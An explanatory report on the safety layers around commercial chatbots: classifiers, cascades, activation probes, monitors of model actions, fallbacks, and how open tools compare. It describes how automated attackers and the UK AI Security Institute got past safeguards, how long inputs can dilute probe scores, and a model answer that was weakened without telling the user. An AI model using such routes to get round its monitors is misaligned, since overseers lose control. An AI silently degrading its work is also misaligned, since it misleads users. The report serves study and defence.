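# Open-source versions of commercial chatbot safety and reliability layers, and how they compare

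## What are a chatbot's safety and reliability layers, and what counts as replicating them?

A commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a language model with other software around it. Some of that software limits harm by checking who is asking, screening questions and replies, and keeping records that let staff ban accounts later. Some is meant to improve accuracy by looking up sources or comparing draft answers with them. The chatbot's safeguard stack is the full set of these layers, from the model's own safety training to account bans. The operator, who runs the service, decides which layers to use.

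Companies keep most of their stacks private. But anyone can now download a capable open-weight model (one whose developer has released the trained weights) and add free tools that do some of the same screening and checking. Whether the result counts as a copy depends on what one compares.

The open tools are recent, and the early ones are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2022 OpenAI published a paper on training a classifier for hateful, sexual and violent content, and opened a moderation endpoint, a hosted service that classifies any text a developer sends it. Nvidia released NeMo Guardrails, an open toolkit for placing rules and checks around a chatbot, in April 2023. That December Meta released the first Llama Guard, an open-weight guard model. It was built only to judge whether a prompt or response broke a safety policy, the written rules on which content is acceptable. More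 guard models have appeared since. *Foundation Models as Guardrails*, a 2025 survey by Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, lists several that process images as well as text, and a public training set of 92,000 labeled examples.

### One message from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a toxic chemical. Products use different steps in different orders, and companies disclose only part of their setup, but a chatbot usually handles the question something like this.

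The service first checks the account to decide what the user can access, and may consider subscription, likely age and past violations. Anthropic offers its Claude Mythos 5.2 model only to organizations it has verified, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). OpenAI can also adjust the model's behavior to the user. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company considers high-risk.

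The service then adds a system prompt, a usually hidden block of standing instructions on facts, tone and limits, before the user's words. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, Claude's apps add one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage habits such as discussing topics objectively.

An input classifier checks the message next and can block it before the main model runs. Because the classifier has to run on every message, operators want it to use little compute. A common solution is a cascade, in which a fast classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious messages to a slower, more accurate one.

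If the message gets through, it reaches the model, whose training is itself a layer. Developers train models to refuse some requests and answer others with care. The model may also retrieve web pages or documents before it replies. This is for grounding, which means tying the answer to sources meant to support it.

An output classifier then checks the model's answer, sometimes while it is still being written, and can cut it off or replace it with a refusal. This catches harmful answers to questions that looked harmless. Some products also check accuracy by looking for claims that the sources do not support, then rewriting or removing them, a step known as correction. This is a separate job because the answer to the chemical question could pass every safety filter and still give the wrong boiling point.

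The last layer works after the conversation. The operator logs activity and looks for patterns that no single message would reveal. At OpenAI, accounts that cross a risk threshold go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a person, who can restrict or ban the account.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of one safety filter, sorted every prompt into four outcomes: blocked at input, refused by the model, blocked at output, or answered. A user of a commercial chatbot sees only a refusal or an answer, and usually can't tell which layer was responsible.

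### The model, the API and the chatbot

Comparisons of open and closed systems often mix up the bare model, the developer API and the finished chatbot. The bare model is the trained weights and the code needed to run them. The developer API lets other people's software send prompts to a company and get text back. The finished chatbot is the product the public uses, with all its layers.

A commercial model's API can have layers of its own. Filters, hidden prompts, search tools and sampling settings can all shape a closed system's output, so an outsider cannot safely attribute the behavior to the language model inside. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls this the credit assignment problem. The layers can also differ between two APIs from the same company. OpenAI runs a monitor on GPT-6 Astra that checks for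 actions the user did not intend. The monitor covers the Responses API but not the Chat Completions API, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

Companies' own safety scores add to the confusion. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests on Astra without system-level safeguards, to make sure the model's underlying behavior was good enough. Testing this is sensible, but the resulting score covers only one layer of ChatGPT.

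In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through the API and the chat interface of seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems between March and May 2026. They used nine benchmarks, ran every question five times, and switched off memory and tools where they could. API accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The two rankings of the systems matched only loosely, with a mean rank correlation of 0.52 (1 would mean an identical order). The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, which checks whether a model sides with the storyteller in a moral dispute whichever way the story goes. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the chat interface, where higher means less sycophantic.

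These models are no longer the newest. Wang and colleagues also could not confirm that the API and the chat interface ran the same version of each model, so some of the gap may be due to version differences rather than the layers.

The evidence on content moderation in particular is thinner. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 sensitive statements in October 2025. GPT-4o, used as a judge, classed 18% of each chatbot's web replies as moderated, compared with 13% of ChatGPT's API replies and 9% of Gemini's. A separate classifier put the rates at 82% for the web and 58% for the API. Both methods found more moderation on the web, but their rates differed widely, and GPT-4o matched the human annotators' moderation judgments only about half the time. The comparison was also flawed because the same instruction was sent as a system prompt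 through the API but as part of the user's message on the web. The web versions were probably stricter that month, but it is unclear by how much.

The chat interface is not always more careful than the API. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 long conversations in which a simulated user drifted into conspiracies or delusions. ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API, and reinforced or escalated the problem much less. With ChatGPT-5 the pattern was reversed, though the gap was smaller. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast rated a pseudo-scientific claim at a steady 75 through the API but at zero on the web, although the two had nearly matched in November 2025. So no fixed correction can convert an API score into a chatbot score, and an open stack that beats a company's API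 does not necessarily beat its chatbot.

### Four degrees of replication

Someone who says that an open tool replicates a commercial layer could mean any of four things.

In the strictest sense, replicating a layer means that the company has released the same component it uses itself. Meta has done this with LlamaFirewall, a set of checks for insecure code, agents that stray from their task, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get help that the policy forbids). *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) notes that Meta runs it in production. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard does not meet this standard. OpenAI's own stack includes a safety reasoner, a guard model that reasons through a written policy before it gives a verdict, which the company describes as "similar to" gpt-oss-safeguard, but that description leaves unclear how similar the two are.

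A looser form of replication copies only the design. OpenAI has disclosed that it uses a cascade, in which fast topic classifiers run before the safety reasoner. A team that trained its own small classifier and ran it before gpt-oss-safeguard would be copying that design, but its data and thresholds would differ from OpenAI's, and its system would probably make different mistakes.

The open tool may instead do the same job in another way. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI monitors the model with activation classifiers, which examine its internal activations rather than its text, and pauses the answer midway if they flag a problem. A developer could hold back the whole answer until an ordinary guard model has checked it. Both methods stop a harmful answer before the user has all of it, but the second makes every user wait longer for the answer to start.

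Finally, two tools may get the same measured result. An open filter and a closed one perform equally well on a test if they catch the same share of harmful prompts and wrongly block the same share of harmless ones, regardless of how each is built.

None of these guarantees the others. The same component will behave differently under another policy or threshold. Copying a layer also may not reproduce its effect. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' system prompts to their API calls, answers became about as inconsistent from run to run as those in the chat interface, but the average absolute accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. People who only want to run a safe service will care most about the measured result, while an auditor who needs to know why a message was blocked will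 care much more about the component.

### Open in which sense?

"Open" is just as hard to define. Open weights let anyone run and adapt a model. Michaelov and colleagues count a model as open-weight if its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into units), the architecture and enough code to run it. Their definition doesn't require the training data or training code, which a few research models such as OLMo and Pythia also provide.

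Open code matters most for tools like NeMo Guardrails that connect other components. Anyone can read how such a tool routes a message, but the model that evaluates the message may still be closed and available only through an API. Open training data lets others retrain a classifier and check whether its training set included the test questions, which would inflate its scores.

People tend to forget the policy, which is the set of rules a filter applies. A guard model can be open in every other respect and still give different results from a commercial filter because its rules are different. OpenAI publishes usage policies for its customers but keeps the internal policies behind its safeguards private, so outsiders who find a difference often cannot tell which classifier is wrong, or whether either is. Partial openness is also common. Anthropic publishes only one version of the core system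 prompt for each current Claude model, and that version is used in some chats with web search turned off.

### Reading the scores

Four counts summarize most tests of these layers. The table below shows them for the Jev filter, which scores each prompt for harmfulness and, in this test, blocked those scoring above 0.50. The prompts are from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that only look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The bottom row assumes the benchmark's standard 250 safe prompts.

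| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 181 | 19 | 200 |
| Safe prompts | 24 | 226 | 250 |

Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the filter catches, 181 out of 200, or 90.5%. The false positive rate is the share of safe prompts that it wrongly blocks, 24 out of 250, or 9.6%. This rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, since XSTest's safe prompts are deliberately easy to misread. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that are unsafe, 181 out of 205, or 88.3%.

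F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 89.4%. F1 is useful for ranking filters, but it doesn't show whether a filter's errors are mostly missed unsafe prompts or blocked safe ones. Precision and F1 also depend on the share of unsafe prompts in the test, which is usually far higher than in real use.

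All of these figures are measured at a single threshold, which the operator chooses. With a higher threshold, the filter blocks fewer safe prompts but misses more unsafe ones, and lowering it has the opposite effect. A filter can therefore look safer than a rival just because someone set its threshold lower, so a recall figure means little without a false positive rate.

A score can describe the filter alone or the whole system. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defenses against jailbreaks, measures the two separately. One measure is the share of attacks that get past the filter. The other, the attack success rate, counts only attacks that get past the filter and also draw a harmful answer from the model. The two kinds of score also differ on XSTest, whose prompts are plain requests rather than attacks. Jev let 19 unsafe prompts through, but the model answered only 15 of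 them. Jev also blocked 24 safe prompts, and the model refused three more that Jev had passed, so users would have met 27 needless refusals.

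## How do commercial chatbots screen conversations for harmful content?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published part of their designs for catching dangerous requests. All three have worked on cascades and now examine the model's internal activations as well as the text. They differ more in how they train their classifiers and in what happens to the user when a classifier flags something.

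### A check on the topic, then a check for harm

OpenAI's misuse monitor for GPT-6 Astra scans the messages of every conversation in two tiers. The first is a fast classifier that checks whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the areas where OpenAI thinks the model could contribute to severe harm. It checks only the topic, so a student's question about how vaccines work and a request for help growing a dangerous virus should both go on to the second tier, while messages on unrelated topics should not.

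A small model suits the first tier because recognizing that a message is about viruses is much easier than telling whether the sender means harm. An unnecessary flag uses only some extra computing time, since the first tier does not block anything itself. OpenAI runs several topic classifiers, and a flag from any one of them is enough to send a message on for further checking. Some use the model's activations, and others are updated versions of the classifiers from GPT-5.5 and earlier. If two classifiers each missed 5% of the relevant messages and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.25% would get past both. Real classifiers tend to miss some of the same messages, so the actual gain is smaller.

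The second tier, the safety reasoner, determines which part of OpenAI's threat taxonomy, if any, the model's response falls under, and blocks the response if the company rates that kind of help as high-risk. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, an internal safety reasoner scored within two percentage points of the open-weight model on two public moderation tests. Those tests cover toxic and otherwise offensive text, so they are weak evidence of how either would handle virology.

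Dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes, cause much of the difficulty in screening. OpenAI deliberately makes the monitor stricter than the model, blocking some dual-use help that the model's training would allow, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or developing chains of software exploits. Vetted researchers can apply for looser settings.

OpenAI also trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompt. For example, if the model complies with 2% of attacks and the classifiers miss 10%, then 0.2% of attacks get through both when the failures are unrelated, but the full 2% get through if the classifiers miss every attack the model complies with.

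OpenAI tested the monitor on borderline cases drawn from real traffic, conversations its investigators had collected, and synthetic examples of behavior it had not yet seen in use. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity checked the cases. OpenAI found that the safety reasoner did about as well as GPT-5.5's. Because the cases were meant to be hard, the result does not indicate how often the monitor interrupts an ordinary biology student.

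Astra's misalignment monitor checks for actions the user did not intend. It examines the model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before and between actions). The monitor runs while the model works, without holding each step for approval. It can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm may occur first. The misuse monitor can more easily intervene before harm occurs because it mostly checks text, which is harmless until someone receives it.

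OpenAI's safeguards vary by model. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models in the GPT-6 family, launched with the safeguards of their GPT-5.6 predecessors. The two-tier design described above is for GPT-6 Astra, and its components may differ in the newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), appeared on November 17. The newer model still has classifiers around it, since SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers versions with the biology classifiers switched on and off. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the safeguards as its strongest yet. OpenAI has also added protections against distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards are stricter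 too.

### Training classifiers from written rules

A classifier needs thousands of labeled examples, which are hard to get for weapons. Few real users ask for help with nerve agents, and a company would rather not collect detailed answers from experts. Anthropic therefore writes down the rules and has a language model generate the examples from them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It starts with a constitution, which here means a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. (Anthropic also uses the word for a much broader document about Claude's character.) The list needs both kinds so that the classifier can learn the boundary between them. For example, a rule against explaining how to make mustard gas is more useful alongside one that permits recipes for mustard.

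A language model then writes prompts and answers that fall under each rule. The team varies the wording, style and language of these examples so that the classifiers do not learn to spot only a few phrases, and adds many harmless requests to reduce false alarms. It trains two classifiers on this data, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer. The answer classifier produces a new score after every token, the small unit of text a model writes at each step, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

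The main advantage is that the company can change its policy without collecting new data by hand. It edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. But the classifier has the same gaps as the rules and generated examples, which don't cover all the ways real users phrase things.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor, which changed three things. First, it uses an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The original system judged the prompt and the answer separately, but the meaning of an answer often depends on the question. For example, instructions to mix two liquids and keep them cool could be for a school experiment or for something dangerous.

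Judging whole exchanges takes more computing power, so the second change was a cascade, with a light classifier in front of a stronger one. The average cost per exchange is

cost = cost of first stage + (share escalated × cost of second stage)

For illustration, if the first stage used a tenth as much computation as the second and escalated 5% of exchanges, the total would be 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.15, or 15% of the computation needed to run the stronger classifier on everything. The actual two-stage system, which also included updated models and other optimizations, cut the extra computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone and was similarly robust.

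The cascade also makes false alarms less harmful, because a flag from the first stage triggers a second check instead of the refusal it would trigger in a single-stage system. If the first stage flagged 5% of harmless exchanges and the second stage wrongly confirmed 1% of those, 0.05% of harmless exchanges would be refused. The first stage can therefore flag far more traffic than an operator could tolerate if each flag meant a refusal, so a fairly weak model that needs little compute is good enough. But the second stage cannot recover harmful exchanges that the first one missed. Two stages that each catch 95% of the harmful exchanges they receive will together catch about 90%.

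The third change was to add linear probes, simple classifiers that use the model's activations. The table compares the two generations.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifiers judge | Prompt and answer separately | The answer within the whole exchange |
| Refusals on production traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers | 0.05% |
| Computing cost | 23.7% on top of the model's own | One fortieth of the exchange classifier's |
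| Human red-teaming | Over 3,000 hours, on an early prototype | Over 1,700 hours |

The rows are only partly comparable. The two cost figures have different baselines, so their ratio is meaningless. The refusal figures clearly show an improvement, but the first is an increase over the refusals Claude already made, while the second is the new system's refusal rate.

Red-teaming hours measure how long people tried to break the system, and their significance depends heavily on who those people were and what they could see. In the 2025 test, no participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that worked on most of the forbidden questions and drew out as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That test used a prototype, but the table's refusal and cost figures are for a later version tested only with automated methods. The 2026 team also reported strong protection against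 universal jailbreaks. Neither result rules out a narrower attack that works on one question.

One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming of Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents and excluding the models doing the attacking. OpenAI found new jailbreaks and says it added mitigations for them. Four outside firms then found none that met the company's criteria for severity. Their testers could see which stage of the stack had blocked an attempt, so their failure to find one is more informative than the same failure by ordinary users. Nobody can convert GPU-hours into hours of human effort, so these figures do not show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's stack is harder to break.

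### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These are its activations, and they carry information about what the text means. A linear probe turns one such list into a score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h values are the activations, and the w values and b are weights that the developer has learned from labeled examples. A high score suggests that the conversation resembles the harmful examples. The probe needs little computation. If the list has 8,000 numbers, it needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a separate guard model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion. The difference is so large because the probe reuses the results of the chatbot model's own processing of the text.

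OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. Besides helping to identify topics, on Astra they watch over some higher-risk uses while the answer is still streaming to the user:

1. The model writes the answer and the user sees it appear.
2. The classifiers monitor the activations for patterns that suggest harmful content is about to follow.
3. If they find one, the system stops sending text to the user.
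4. A separate check determines whether the content really is harmful.
5. If it is, the system blocks the rest of the answer. Otherwise the text continues.

A false alarm at step 2 only briefly delays a harmless request, so OpenAI can make this classifier sensitive. Anthropic can let its first stage flag a lot of traffic for the same reason. However, activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune new classifiers for each one. Moving an ordinary text classifier to a new model takes much less work.

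In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic found that combining a probe with an external text classifier worked better than using the external classifier alone. The two work from different information and presumably make different mistakes. Probes also account for much of the final reduction in compute. The cascade of text classifiers had already cut compute to between a fifth and a sixth of what the exchange classifier used, and the final system cut it by another factor of about seven, to one fortieth.

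The team trained its probes with logit smoothing, which averages the raw scores of neighboring tokens. Without it, a single odd word could stop an answer. This problem is much more serious in long conversations, and Google's work on Gemini mostly addresses it there.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect cyber misuse. Probes that worked well on short inputs did badly on long ones. This ruled out the simplest designs for real use, because chatbot users now paste in whole books and code repositories.

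The simplest way for a probe to combine the scores of many tokens into one verdict is to average them, but this can cause the system to miss a harmful passage in a long document. Suppose harmful tokens score +5, harmless ones score −1, and the system flags any average above zero. In a message of 200 tokens, 50 of them harmful, the average is +0.5 and the system flags it. If the same 50 tokens appear in an otherwise harmless document of 10,000 tokens, the average falls to −0.97 and the system doesn't flag it.

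An attention probe is a more sophisticated version that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. This helps less as the text gets longer, because the weights have to add up to one and every extra token takes a small share. If each harmful token gets about 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the 50 harmful tokens in the 200-token message together receive 98% of the total weight, but in a million-token document they would receive less than 1%.

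One of Google's new designs, MultiMax, avoids this by taking the highest score instead of a weighted average, so adding harmless text around a passage doesn't lower the result. The risk is more false alarms on long texts, which give the probe more chances to be wrong. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, a 200-token message would almost never set off a false alarm, but a million-token document would do so 63% of the time. One remedy is to average the scores over short stretches of text and take the highest average, so that only a run of suspicious tokens counts. Anthropic's smoothing is similar.

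Training on long inputs takes a lot of compute because the developer has to compute activations for every token of every example. Google's results suggest that the new architecture can largely replace such training for handling long inputs. Probes also have to handle conversations with many turns and attempts to evade detection, and for these the team needed more varied training data as well as a better architecture.

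The best results for the money came from pairing a probe with a prompted classifier, which is a general language model instructed to judge whether a conversation is harmful. The prompted classifier is more accurate than the probe, which is extremely cheap, but it costs about as much per conversation as any other call to a language model. Most conversations are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so the probe can classify them alone, and only the uncertain ones go to the prompted classifier. By the cost formula above, the total is then a tiny fixed amount plus the price of running the prompted classifier on those few cases. This loses little accuracy, because the probe's mistakes are concentrated among the uncertain cases. The pair can be more accurate than the prompted classifier alone if the probe is right about some clear cases that the prompted classifier would get wrong.

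The team says its findings informed the probes Google now uses in public versions of Gemini, but this statement doesn't describe the live system or specify which of the tested designs Google chose. Google also had some early success using AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test changes to code, to search for better probes.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can access its activations, just as these companies can access those of their own models. A developer who uses a closed model through an API normally cannot, and can screen only the input and output text.

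### Refusing, falling back or holding back

Once a classifier has confirmed a problem, operators usually refuse the request. Anthropic took another approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. When one of these fires, the system passes the request to a less capable Claude model and notifies the user. By August, that model was Claude Opus 5.

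A fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, because someone with an innocent question about a blood test still gets an answer from a weaker model. The operator can therefore be more cautious about what the strongest model handles. This works only if the weaker model is less dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the fallback, Opus 5, is less capable in biology and so can't help a malicious user as much.

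Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It says the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. At launch, it warned users that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it expected harmless requests to trigger them sometimes.

In August, Anthropic retuned the biology classifiers. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users should now see far fewer of them when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

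The 85% is a relative figure, so the actual rates before and after the update are unclear. If "almost all" is close to literal, and people kept asking the same kinds of questions, roughly one biology query in seven would still have led to a fallback after the update. The only absolute figure from the launch is secondhand, from Tech Jack Solutions (2026), which cites Anthropic as saying that fewer than 5% of sessions on average involve a fallback. That figure can't be meaningfully combined with the 85%, because it covers more than biology and counts sessions, each of which may contain many messages.

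It is also unclear how much more harmful content the classifier misses after the change, if any. Raising the classifier's threshold alone would have meant fewer false alarms but more misses. Rewriting the rules and retraining can in principle reduce one without increasing the other, and Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Anthropic also checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. But "generally" could mean many different detection rates, and the announcement includes no recall figure to set against the 85%.

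Fallbacks make a chatbot harder to evaluate from outside. If a tester sends Fable 5 a hundred biology questions, Opus 5 may answer many of them, and the score will then reflect a mix of the two models. The fallback notice lets the tester separate their answers.

Fable 5 also restricted some uses of the model for AI research. The system made Claude less effective without telling the user, rather than switching to another model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't. A user who gets a deliberately weakened answer may mistake it for the model's best effort and act on it. Tech Jack Solutions describes the invisible downgrade as the arrangement before June 11, 2026, which suggests that Anthropic changed it within days of the launch.

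OpenAI's safeguards on Astra are more visible, but they also interrupt people. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity and tasks where an agent runs for a long time. When the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users may be able to review what happened and continue. Tasks run through the API stop instead.

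### What the companies keep secret

These accounts give enough detail for a competent team to build something similar, but not to reproduce the original or check how well it works.

OpenAI calls the thresholds of its misalignment monitor conservative but does not give their values. Without them, an outsider who built the same cascade would not know how much traffic each stage should pass on, or how many misses the company accepts in return for fewer false alarms.

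The full policies are also private, including the taxonomy that OpenAI's safety reasoner applies. Anthropic's August announcement explains how staff rewrote the biology constitution but does not include the text. The omission matters more for Anthropic's method than for most, because Anthropic generates the training data from the rules.

The companies also don't publish their training data. OpenAI says it trained Astra's biology refusals on a mixture of real, synthetic and partly synthetic examples, but this doesn't tell readers what the examples contain. The companies have good reason not to publish thousands of dangerous requests and answers, even invented ones.

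OpenAI's leadership used an internal Safeguards Report when deciding whether to release Astra, but the company has published only a summary. It says the full version contains details that could help attackers. This is plausible, since OpenAI also says that access to the safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought made it easier for its own red-teamers to find weaknesses. But without the full report, the public can't see all the evidence behind the conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient.

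Nearly all the disclosures above concern biological, chemical and cyber misuse. OpenAI's two-tier monitor screens for those topics, Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5 focus on classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, and Google tested its probes on cyber misuse. The companies have concentrated on the misuse they fear would do the most damage, which is a tiny part of what people ask chatbots about.

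Harassment, sexual content, self-harm and hate speech are much more common, but little is public about how chatbots screen for them. For self-harm and violence, OpenAI mentions a system called safety context that combines warning signs from different conversations, because a single message may not reveal that someone is in danger. OpenAI doesn't explain how the system detects those signs or how long it keeps them. For teenagers, OpenAI also limits some sensitive content, encourages breaks and gives parents controls.

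So there is almost no design to copy for everyday harms. Outsiders have to infer how the screening works from the chatbots' replies. Lipphardt and colleagues did this using two counting methods, which gave very different results.

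## How much do the layers around a model add to its safety?

The most direct way to measure a layer's effect is to give a model the same prompts with and without it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues did this in 2025 for Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, using 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that worked from 86% to 4.4%. So the model's own training stopped 14% of the attacks, and the classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest.

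This comparison is cleaner than most because only the classifiers changed. But the model is now two years old, and the attacks were fixed, whereas a person who gets blocked tries something else. Newer evidence comes mostly from the documents that companies publish at launch. These cover more layers, but the versions they compare often differ in more than one way.

### One model in two configurations

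Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that defend critical software. Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, attempts at distillation, and work on building frontier language models. At launch, flagged requests in Claude's apps were sent to Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, but developers can turn on the fallback.

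Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has scores for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though not always on the same tests. For cybersecurity, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with all safeguards off. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Mythos 5 completed 78% of the graded steps. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. The flag came after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so the model had usually started on the attack before the safeguards would have intervened.

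The protection this provides depends on which model takes over. Anthropic considers Fable 5 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and publishes no separate cyber scores for it. The gap between the cyber scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is therefore the best available estimate of how much cyber capability the safeguards block.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing working exploits for Firefox flaws | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 |
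| ExploitBench steps achieved | 78% | 40% | 38 |
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 |

The safeguards cut the model's success at writing Firefox exploits by about 90%, but they have little effect on reproducing known flaws, which Opus 4.8 does almost as well. Opus 4.8 also has some cyber safeguards, so an ordinary Fable 5 user may get less help than its column suggests.

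No one in those tests tried to get around the safeguards. To test that, Anthropic built an automated attacker that could work for up to 400 turns and rewind the conversation after a block. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, each with its default safeguards. The models differ as well as the safeguards, so the test doesn't isolate the safeguards' effect. But Anthropic had picked tasks that Opus 4.7 could usually do, so Fable 5 is unlikely to have failed for lack of skill. Some of its failures may have been the model's own refusals rather than blocks by the safeguards.

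Human experts got further. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to single cyber questions. After about two more days, it sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but it could not reliably get the model to complete a long task. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the times to compare products. Another of Anthropic's testers tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and got no harmful answers. The safeguards probably work much better against publicly known attacks than against attacks that experts design for them.

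### Everyday harms and the system prompt

Fable 5's extra classifiers don't cover subjects such as self-harm or eating disorders and made no clear difference there, but the system prompt did. Anthropic tested the model both through the API with no system prompt and with a near-final version of the prompt used on claude.ai.

| Test | Mythos 5, API | Fable 5, API | Fable 5, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
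| Harmful single requests handled safely | 97.09% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Harmless single requests refused | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Risky requests about disordered eating handled safely | 97.88% | 97.88% | 99.67% |
| Child-safety conversations handled appropriately | 89% | 88% | 96% |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations handled appropriately | 54% | 58% | 96% |

On single requests, the prompt cut unsafe replies from 3.1% to 1.5%. But it also raised needless refusals from about one in 10,000 harmless requests to one in 200.

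The effect was much larger in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without the prompt, the model sometimes suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, advice that clinicians dispute. It also applied diagnostic labels that users had not mentioned, such as depression, to their distress. Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai prompt to address these responses, and they became less common. The model also tended to validate self-harm as an effective way of coping, which was harder to change with a prompt.

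The 96% score calls for some caution because the test was probably small. The API score's margin of error is 14 points either way, which suggests only about 50 conversations. Anthropic also revised the prompt after finding the faults, so the 96% may partly reflect a fix for cases it already knew about. Even so, a gain of 38 points is too large to be chance. Developers who use Fable 5 through the API don't get this protection unless they write a similar prompt themselves.

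The prompt also changed which model looked safest. On the same self-harm test, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74% through the API and Fable 5 scored 58%. On claude.ai, Sonnet 4.6 scored 82% and Fable 5 scored 96%, so someone choosing a chatbot from the API scores would have picked the one that scored lower there.

### The cost in useful work

Comparing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also gives an estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance on legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safeguard and fell back to Opus 4.8, which scores 82.7% on its own.

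If the fallbacks had hit trials at random, the expected score would have been

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. Some of that difference may be noise. The classifiers may also trigger most often on the tasks where the stronger model has the biggest advantage, or switching models midway may itself lower the score.

The classifiers barely affect scores on tasks where they rarely fire. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary software repairs, the two configurations scored 80.3% and 80%. But Anthropic gives no Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task.

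### Instructions hidden in web pages

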